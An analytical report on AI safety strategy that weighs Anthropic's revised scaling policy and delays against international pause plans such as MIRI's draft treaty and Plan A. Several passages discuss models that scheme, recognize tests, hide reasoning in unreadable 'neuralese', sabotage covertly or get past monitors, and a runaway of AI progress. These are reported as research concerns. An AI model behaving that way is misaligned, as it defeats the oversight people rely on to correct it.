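An appendix covers delay. Its two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold:

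- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

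The first is a promise to use up a lead by delaying, with all the limits of that strategy. The second applies only if every relevant rival has already solved the problem. Neither requires a delay when a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown, which is the most likely situation if leads stay this short. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

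Anthropic may also decide to go ahead when AI across the industry poses a high risk, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It must then explain its reasoning in a risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the board's members, must both approve the report.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also say that their commitments may depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and during development for a "Critical" one. But OpenAI may relax these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it confirms that the risks have changed and announces the decision. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires an approved safety case before a dangerous model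 is deployed, but the company says its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### A broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, and says this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. But he gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. In a second post, he advises readers to treat the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments," since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

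Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also like the risk reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months, which explain why it thinks going ahead is justified and cover some models that only its staff use.

They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved other companies and governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies deployment won't have the same effect. They agree that the old exceptions made the pledge conditional, but they fault Anthropic for letting people believe it was binding, which seems the fairest version of the complaint.

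Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. A company can keep that kind of promise however slowly the research goes. But if it promises to pause until a safeguard works, it can't know how long it will have to pause.

### Delays without a pledge

Since dropping the pledge, Anthropic has delayed some of its work anyway. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

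By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, Amodei had promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (full statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026)). That sounds like the 2023 pledge, but without a threshold or test. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied.

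Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that Anthropic couldn't build it safely.

Anthropic is also trying a fixed wait. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Alignment and security work are exempt, so safety researchers get the newest model first. If alignment research goes five times as fast as before, those 14 days yield 70 days of progress at the old pace. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would yield 10 to 15 months of progress at the same speed-up.

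A fixed wait delays the company by a known amount of time, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned to make the model safe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude once AI starts rapidly improving itself. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days in total.

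### Safeguards that engineers can build

Anthropic's record on misuse and security is fairly good. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to keep people with modest skills and resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says it did this alone and at a reasonable cost. It had published its plans for the safeguards seven months earlier, so it started work without waiting for a test to show they were needed.

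In the same month, Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against any sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees who might be able to steal one hardly added to it. That is plausible, but a company that writes its own standard can always reduce M by requiring less.

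Since February 2026, Anthropic has also kept a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades itself. The goals are "not hard commitments." By April it had met two of them by launching its ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Neither is much evidence of how fast safeguards can be made, since launching a project is much easier than finishing it.

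A third, more demanding goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks of Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such jailbreaks. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 1, 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as October 6, 2026, almost three months early, after the company built an automated system and compared it with several months of bounties. Compute greatly speeds up this kind of work, as it does automated searches for known kinds of misbehavior.

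The latest training delay seems to have helped too. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests there had been a large backlog.

Money and engineers alone can't provide every kind of security, though. Protection against theft by states, roughly RAND's SL4, is now only a recommendation for the industry, and SL5 seems to need government help. Anthropic also loses business because its filters block some legitimate work. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees with Amodei that the company's aggressive biology filters came at substantial cost. Safeguards can also lag behind models. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers improve.

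### When the tests stop giving answers

A developer can follow a conditional commitment only if it can tell when the condition holds. In biology, Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials are also time-bound, taking so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

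For misuse, the company can reasonably install the filters even if it doesn't yet know whether the model is dangerous. If the model turns out to be harmless, the company will have wasted some money and annoyed some customers.

Misalignment is harder to guard against. A developer that isn't sure whether its model is scheming can monitor the model and restrict its access, but this helps only while the model is too weak to get around the restrictions. After that, the developer needs evidence about what the model is trying to do.

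The old policy required that evidence once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate misalignment risks and explaining how it had dealt with them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like, and it published a sabotage risk report as a precaution.

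Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and no longer promised an affirmative case. So Anthropic never had to produce the case or stop.

### Has Anthropic crossed the new threshold?

One way to meet the new threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has revised this definition twice. In April it clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough unless the pace of progress also doubled. In July it excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown, such as when the pace would have halved without AI but AI keeps it steady. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

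In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking the models had not.

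METR's broader estimate doesn't settle it either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two judgments can both be true because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects. The company says it is still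 "evaluating the implications."

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

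### What the alignment evidence looks like

Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case about misalignment, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. The argument draws on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its work with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment.

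Anthropic doesn't claim that any one of these makes such a misalignment less likely than "unlikely," and it says two make it only "somewhat unlikely." Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that recognizes tests could weaken several of them at once, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

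Another part of the argument is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic expects safety arguments to rely heavily on these limits in capability at first, and to need more evidence about models' propensities as the risk gets harder to rule out. So the alignment evidence has to improve with each generation just to support the same conclusion, and better filters and tighter security don't provide that evidence.

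### Signs that the safeguards aren't coming

The clearest evidence against the strategy would be if a model crossed a threshold and a large, well-funded effort then failed to produce an affirmative safety case. Outside experts with full access would have to judge the case, because a company can always find its own case convincing. Nobody has run this test yet. Anthropic seems to devote little of its research compute to safety, so a weak case today could reflect a modest effort. The evidence would be stronger if a developer multiplied safety's share of research compute several times for a year and the reviewers still had the same objections.

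Part of the process for such a judgment exists. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold, version 3.4 requires an external review of any heavily redacted risk report covering that model. The reviewers would see an almost complete version of the report and could publish their disagreements.

Repeatedly missing roadmap goals would be another bad sign. One miss would mean little, since Anthropic wants the goals to be ambitious. But if the company kept meeting security goals early while missing alignment goals, it would have good reason to think that effort can't close the alignment gap in time. It could hide this by choosing easier goals. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it, and it keeps old versions of the roadmap online so readers can compare them with the current one.

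The strategy also fails if tests can no longer rule out a danger. The quick biology tests already can't, and tests for the old research threshold came close to the same problem. A cautious developer can treat every unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, which works well when more compute and labor can produce the required safeguard. But if the missing safeguard is evidence that the model isn't scheming, the developer has to stop without knowing how to get the evidence that would let it resume.

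## What would make a pause worth its cost?

A pause requires rivals to stop too, which removes the main problem with stopping alone. But governments must negotiate it, check for cheating and enforce it, and everyone waits longer for any benefits of more capable AI. A pause is worth these drawbacks only if alignment research gets much further relative to capability than it otherwise would.

Supporters of a pause disagree about how it would help alignment research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants the world to stop advancing AI before it becomes dangerous and give researchers as long as they need. The AI Futures Project's Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts, holds it there, and uses vast numbers of these AIs for alignment research. Plan A needs a large speed-up in that research to succeed, while MIRI's plan can succeed without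 any.

### A halt with no deadline

MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), calls for a worldwide halt until researchers have robust solutions to the technical problems. That could take decades, and MIRI says the field doesn't yet know what all the problems are.

Later that year, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned the idea into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. They want nearly every other country to join. If the US halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A halt by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

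The draft forbids using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors must approve and monitor training runs above 10²². Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, must keep it in a monitored facility but can still use it to run existing models.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Without this ban, the limits on training would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and people could train it without having to tell the inspectors.

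Scher and colleagues consider a shorter pause in which AI does the alignment research. They accept that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and building better ones adds to the danger. Those AIs would also have to be aligned already, or people would have to get useful work out of them despite their misalignment. Scher and colleagues doubt both, and think it would be hard to know whether either was true.

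They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they designed a treaty that can last for decades and end early if things go well. Their possible conditions for ending it include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems and an established consensus that its methods work. These conditions largely take time to meet, since more chips can't give a field five years of experience in six months.

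The halt therefore suits research that consists mostly of slow thinking, long observation and argument among experts. Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks some of the necessary insights need decades of uninterrupted work.

One assumption behind the draft is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing AIs weren't obviously capable enough to help much with building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on detecting new training runs. They warned that checking how existing models are used would be much harder. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work, so inspectors would now have to do those checks from the start.

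During a pause that began today, alignment researchers could keep using agents like the ones that beat every human idea in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If such agents only doubled the whole field's pace, thirty years of work would take fifteen.

### Plan A's armies of experts

Plan A begins with a deal between the US and China in the late 2020s. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, describes the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centers that the other side can audit. In the early 2030s, they let companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human experts.

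Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains what happens to alignment during those years in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

1. Developers first make it hard for a misaligned AI to do damage. AIs from several companies watch every AI at work, while other AIs try to get past the monitors so that engineers can strengthen them.
2. Researchers then change the training, see how the AIs change, and try again. They clean up faulty training data, look inside the models, and redesign them to be easier to understand. Kokotajlo thinks that a couple of years and a huge investment could produce AIs that are honest and work hard at their tasks, though nobody could prove they would stay that way in every situation.
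3. Developers put enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.
4. The AIs develop new kinds of systems that people have much stronger reasons to trust, perhaps including mathematical proofs about how they behave.

In the scenario, this is enough for the AIs to start building superintelligence in 2040. If it weren't, governments could extend the pause for as long as they liked.

Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs that are as good as human researchers and think 100 times as fast could solve it in a few years.

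Suppose the pause at expert level lasts five years and the AIs do everything except the slow steps 100 times as fast as people. To finish the 360 months of work in the earlier example, they need only a sixfold overall speed-up, which they can reach even if almost 16% of the work has to go at human speed. A developer with the same AIs and a six-month lead can finish in time only if that share is below 0.7%. Plan A still needs compute to convert into alignment, but it can succeed with a much lower limit on the overall speed-up than a company relying on its lead can. If the work comes to 1,200 months, the slow share has to be below about 4% to finish within the five-year pause.

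Some of the slow steps come from the nature of the problem. Kokotajlo expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo training runs, perhaps with a different design. A misaligned AI may also hide its misalignment, so developers can't simply test for it and move on. Safe designs may also be less efficient. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Future models might instead pass along internal signals that nobody can read, an approach called "neuralese." If neuralese were five times as efficient, a developer that stuck to readable reasoning would need five times the compute for the same result.

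Kokotajlo says people at MIRI expect the plan to fail before the billion researchers get to work, because they think the people in charge will approve AIs that only seem aligned. The results from 2026 give some support to both sides. Agents are good at training measured failures out of small models, which is much of what the second stage involves. But newer models often suspect that they are being tested, and nobody has shown how to tell an honest expert-level AI from one that behaves well because someone is watching. More compute would help much more clearly with training out measured failures than with telling those two kinds of AI apart.

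*AI 2040* puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at between 5% and 20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe. He worries most that regulators will mistakenly approve something dangerous.

### Would research stall without stronger models?

The best-known argument that a pause would harm alignment research comes from Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of AI models at the research group EleutherAI. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she argued that alignment researchers learn by trying ideas on real systems and seeing what goes wrong. Before large language models, they had little to test their ideas on, and she thought most of their work was poor. She expected a pause to leave researchers speculating again about systems they couldn't study. In this report's terms, she thought alignment was model-bound.

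Belrose was right that alignment researchers need real models, but they don't necessarily need the next one. Chen and colleagues' agents made progress on small models, and most of the gains carried over to larger ones. There is also plenty left to do on existing models. Scher and colleagues list problems that developers still hadn't solved in the models of 2025, such as jailbreaks, lying to users, and cheating to get a high score. The comparison with the years before language models is also weak, because a halt today would leave researchers with far more capable systems than Belrose could study in 2023.

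Other evidence supports Belrose's view. According to Kokotajlo, the Hugging Face break-in combined kinds of misbehavior that researchers had already seen separately. Those had appeared in weaker models, but it took a stronger one to combine them in a real attack. Models have also become more suspicious of tests as they have improved.

Since 2023, researchers have gained a second reason to want stronger models, because they now use models to do some of the research. If researchers mainly need better AI help with their work, Plan A provides it by letting capability rise to expert level, while MIRI's halt does not. If they need to study superhuman AI to learn how to align it, alignment research eventually stalls under both plans, though later under Plan A.

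Even then, a pause could help people study each generation of AI systems thoroughly before building the next, and Gan's model suggests that waiting for better ones gains little.

### How long can the world hold its breath?

If Carlsmith is right that human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, restraint without AI labor on alignment research has to last a very long time. But countries that pause together gain time only while their agreement holds.

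One *AI 2040* author guesses that an international deal would have a 35% to 40% chance of collapsing or becoming badly weakened within five years. At that rate, the deal would have roughly a 40% chance of surviving intact for ten years and a 5% to 8% chance of surviving intact for thirty. Outright collapse makes up about half of the estimated risk. If only collapse is counted, the deal would have about a 30% chance of lasting thirty years.

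The rate might not stay the same, though. An agreement that has survived ten years may be safer than a new one, because countries get used to it and build institutions around it. Some past agreements have lasted and others haven't. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

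Alexander gives three other reasons not to wait too long. Plan A estimates that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss could reach a runaway acceleration of AI progress in a little over ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so someone could eventually train a dangerous model on equipment a university might own. Meanwhile, the world remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that aligned AI might reduce. He thinks these reasons allow for a delay of a decade or more, but not a century.

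MIRI's draft deals with the second of these by restricting research on both algorithms and chips. Alexander worries that stopping this progress entirely could require heavy-handed government control or hold back the whole economy. Scher and colleagues also admit that inspections could leak sensitive information, that governments could abuse their new powers, and that the US would give up its technological lead. But they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

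People would also give up very different things under the two plans. Under MIRI's halt, they keep today's AI but go without anything more capable, perhaps for decades. Under Plan A, the economy grows so fast that governments limit it to doubling once a year, and by the late 2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Plan A should seem a much smaller sacrifice to anyone who thinks the main harm of delay is early death from curable disease, as Bostrom's model assumes, but people who fear rapid social change may prefer the halt. Kokotajlo himself expects life under Plan A to be "very bewildering and scary."

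A milder measure might have fewer drawbacks than either. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and training. He estimates that they now use about half for research and training, and that the rule might slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. If dangerous AI is four years away at the current pace, halving the pace adds another four years. But alignment research would also have to come out of that 20%, so unless the rule exempts it, companies may cut safety work along with other research.

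### Plan A's dry tinder

Plan A holds back algorithms but lets companies keep building data centers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, thinks this could leave the world worse off than not pausing at all. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates, then filling the city with dry wood.

In the scenario, the stock of AI chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. A 100-fold rise is two tenfold rises, so if the deal breaks down in 2033, runaway progress would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. If it breaks down in 2040, after four tenfold rises, runaway progress would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600. A process that would have taken a year would take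 about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research, published the day after the scenario, gives a slightly higher estimate with a wide range. It says that cutting compute tenfold would make the runaway six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Raising those numbers to the second and fourth powers shows how much the uncertainty matters:

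| Effect of each tenfold rise | Year-long runaway, if the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times faster | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times faster | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times faster | 6 days | 2 hours |

The 2040 column probably exaggerates the speed of the runaway. The estimate is for a tenfold fall in compute, but Davidson applies it to a 10,000-fold rise. Amdahl's law limits capability research as well. If 1% of the year's work has to run at its original speed, the runaway takes at least three and a half days, however many chips there are, and if 5% does, it takes at least 18 days. Even so, a government would have very little time to notice and react.

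Algorithms, as well as chips, could drive rapid AI progress if a pause broke down. Under Plan A, companies can keep inventing algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who breaks the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. Davidson adds that over time more companies and countries will have enough chips to do this, and each may be tempted to go first for fear that another will.

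How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If a runaway is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly raise the risk. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent a runaway, and the risk of extinction is only 10%, the extra chips could raise that risk a great deal.

### Kill switches

Plan A would give each side the power to disable or destroy the other's new chips. Each country's new chips would work only while they kept receiving a coded message from the other country. Both countries would also build their new data centers abroad, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. American data centers might be in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, both countries would be left with roughly the chips they had before the deal.

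Davidson doubts that this would work fast enough. If inspectors take several days to notice a violation, the runaway may be over by then. The cheating country could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system, or secretly disable the kill switches and send troops to defend its data centers. With more than two AI powers, it is also unclear who should be able to destroy whose chips.

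He is most worried that nobody would enforce the deal. If the US cheats and China destroys the American data centers, the US will destroy China's in return. In a nuclear standoff, the fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking, but here it would discourage China from enforcing the deal. China would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of the American economy.

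Kokotajlo accepts that countries might hesitate if the danger seemed moderate, but argues that they would still have had several extra years to study the problem, and that they would act if they were frightened enough. He says he most fears that regulators will mistake a dangerous project for a safe one. A government that makes that mistake won't be frightened enough to destroy anything, so the kill switches wouldn't help.

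Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AIs to destroy the data centers without waiting for human approval. That would solve the problem of hesitation, but people would have to trust an AI with an act of war while still working out how to make AI trustworthy.

### When is the stockpile worth the danger?

The extra chips increase the danger only if the deal fails, and they help alignment mainly while it holds. Let d be the chance that the deal fails before the alignment work is done. Let h be how many percentage points the chips add to the risk of catastrophe if it fails, and b how many they take off if it holds. The stockpile lowers the total risk only if

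(1 − d) × b > d × h.

Suppose the deal has a 40% chance of failing, and the extra chips would raise the risk of catastrophe by 20 points if it fails. To reduce the overall risk, the chips must lower the risk by more than 13 points if the deal holds. If they would raise the risk by 50 points when the deal fails, they must lower it by more than 33 points when the deal holds. That is impossible if the risk under a lasting deal would be only 25% without the extra chips.

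If compute doesn't help with alignment, b is zero and the stockpile only adds danger. It might still make people richer, but that isn't the purpose of the pause.

Gan's model, in which half of safety learning grows with the square root of safety compute, gives a rough idea of how much more compute would speed up that learning. With 100 times the compute, safety learning goes 5.5 times as fast, and with 10,000 times, about 50 times as fast. By Davidson's estimate, the same chips would make a runaway 25 and 625 times as fast. Gan didn't design the formula for such large increases, and it may leave out much of what huge numbers of AI researchers could do. But on these assumptions, adding chips speeds up a runaway much more than it speeds up safety learning.

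Davidson instead proposes freezing the number of chips and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then failed, countries would have to spend years building data centers and chip factories before they could move at full speed. The AI Futures Project considers a similar version worth studying and says it might be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with it.

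He still prefers to build the chips, for two main reasons. With ten times the compute, developers could use a safe design that is ten times less efficient, such as one that keeps its reasoning readable. He also suspects that misalignment comes mostly from new kinds of AI rather than from making existing kinds larger. Davidson agrees that growth through hardware is probably safer while the deal holds.

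Because nobody knows which approach is better, Davidson would freeze hardware first. Governments can easily allow more chips later, but they will be reluctant to destroy valuable ones. This is a good argument as long as the benefit to alignment is uncertain, but it understates how permanent software progress is. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and new algorithms can leak to secret projects, unlike data centers. If governments allow more software progress and later decide that they need more chips after all, they will end up with both better algorithms and more hardware to run them on.

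MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on algorithms and chip design, and lets the treaty's leaders cap chip production so that no country can build up a stockpile and then leave. It keeps existing chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that getting rid of them and the factories that make them might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they think monitoring can make the chips safe enough to keep. In exchange for the smaller stockpile, the world gives up most of the AI labor that Plan A relies on.

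### How a pause could prove to be the wrong plan

The case for a pause with no deadline is hard to disprove. If alignment is still unsolved after ten years, supporters of both plans can say researchers need more time. They may be right, so the useful evidence is how fast the research is moving and what speeds it up.

A thirty-year halt would be hard to justify if alignment research progressed only with each new generation of models. Researchers can check for this now by going back to older models. If teams are still finding new failures and fixes in a model two years after its release, and the fixes work on newer models, then there is still a lot to learn from existing models. If the discoveries stop within a few months despite more people and money, the halt might produce only a few years of useful work.

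A halt could still be worthwhile even if adding people didn't speed up alignment research, as long as the work continued at its old pace. But the case for Plan A would be badly damaged, because five years at expert level would then yield only five years of progress. Developers could test whether extra resources help by giving alignment teams ten times as many agents and chips for a year, keeping the models they study fixed, and having a separate team write hidden tests. If the teams did no better on those tests than similar teams with the usual resources, there would be little reason to build Plan A's stockpile.

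A new model generation changes both the AIs doing the research and the AIs they study, so developers would have to vary the two separately to see which one limits progress. If new agents make much faster progress on old models, the field needs better researchers, and it makes sense to let AIs reach expert level, as in Plan A. If even the best agents learn little until they have a new model to study, stopping at expert level will eventually stall the research as well.

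Plan A also fails if its second stage does. Kokotajlo expects that a couple of years of careful work will produce honest expert-level AIs. If auditors were still catching these AIs in hidden sabotage after five years of retraining, or if attackers kept getting past every improvement to the monitoring, governments would have a billion researchers whose work they couldn't trust. Governments could keep the AIs contained and keep trying, but they should stop adding chips.

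Governments can test the kill switches before they rely on them. One side could stage violations at random, with the other side's consent, to find out how long inspectors take to notice and whether the chips shut down. If inspectors need a week to detect a violation and a runaway would take two weeks, the stockpile is too large. A government that refuses to switch off even a few data centers for a day probably wouldn't destroy much of the economy in a real crisis, though a drill can't show whether a president would.

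A hardware freeze only works if existing chips provide enough compute for safe designs. If the only models people can understand need ten times as much compute as the ones they can't, developers will have to accept much weaker AI or ask for more chips. The freeze would also be failing if secret projects kept catching up by copying the latest algorithms.

A long pause would be a mistake if alignment turned out to be easy. If AI agents solved in weeks problems that people had failed to solve for years, and skeptical outsiders with full access agreed that the solutions worked on the strongest models, each further year of waiting would lead to more deaths and add little safety.

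## Which strategy should one choose while the conversion rate is unknown?

Companies and governments will probably have to choose a strategy before anyone knows how well compute and labor convert into alignment progress. A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how confident someone should be before relying on a lead, and how much it would help to learn more first.

Suppose alignment is either convertible, so that a few months with many AIs yield decades of progress, or it isn't. A careful company that spends its lead on safety avoids catastrophe 70% of the time if alignment is convertible and 10% of the time if it isn't. An international pause avoids catastrophe 55% of the time either way, because it leaves time for slow research. If p is the chance that alignment is convertible, the lead succeeds with probability

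0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.

The lead beats the pause only if p is above 75%. Someone who puts p at 60% thinks alignment is probably convertible, but should still prefer the pause, because the lead succeeds only 46% of the time.

If countries cheat or the deal collapses so often that the pause succeeds only 35% of the time, the break-even falls to about 42%, and the same person should choose the lead instead.

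Both figures for the pause are close to what one forecaster's estimates imply. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a coauthor of the plan, estimates a 95% chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a naive one that only caps compute, and 20% with no slowdown. It also cites a roughly 50% chance that a deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. If a broken deal leaves the world no worse or better off than no deal, the chance of a great future is 57.5% with the well-run slowdown and 35% with the naive one. The coauthor thinks a broken deal could be worse than no deal, because governments would have used up their political support and there might be more chips.

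The post *We're not ready* says a US moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good, even if it were weakly enforced and did nothing to slow progress in hardware or algorithms. But such a pause could be better than doing nothing and still be worse than having a careful company with a lead.

### Which mistake costs more?

Someone who overrates convertibility relies on a lead when alignment isn't convertible. In the example, this lowers the chance of success from 55% to 10%, a loss of 45 percentage points. Someone who underrates convertibility chooses the pause when the lead would have worked, and loses 15 points. Because the first loss is three times the second, the lead is the better choice only if the probability that alignment is convertible is above 75%.

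With the fragile pause, overrating the conversion rate loses 25 points and underrating it loses 35. Caution favors a pause only if the pause is likely to hold.

### Testing before choosing

Now suppose someone can find out whether alignment is convertible before choosing. At p = 60%, a perfect test leads to the lead in 60% of cases and the sturdy pause in the other 40%:

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 55% = 64%.

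That is nine points better than choosing the pause without a test. But real tests make mistakes. Let f be the share of non-convertible cases that the test wrongly passes, and g the share of convertible cases that it wrongly fails. The chance of success, in percent, is then

64 − 18f − 9g.

The table shows the effect of false passes when g is zero.

| Non-convertible cases wrongly passed | Chance of convertibility after a pass | Success if people follow the test |
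|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 64% |
| 10% | 94% | 62% |
| 25% | 86% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% |
| 80% | 65% | 50% |

If the test wrongly passes half of the non-convertible cases, it adds nothing, because a pass raises the chance of convertibility only to 75%, the break-even point. With more false passes, people who trust the test do worse than people who pause without running it.

Gan's model gives another estimate of what evidence is worth. Here the unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides. A regulator wants to promise both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of at most 12 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan infers from the forecasters' judgments, no rule can keep both promises. At 69% or more, at least one can:

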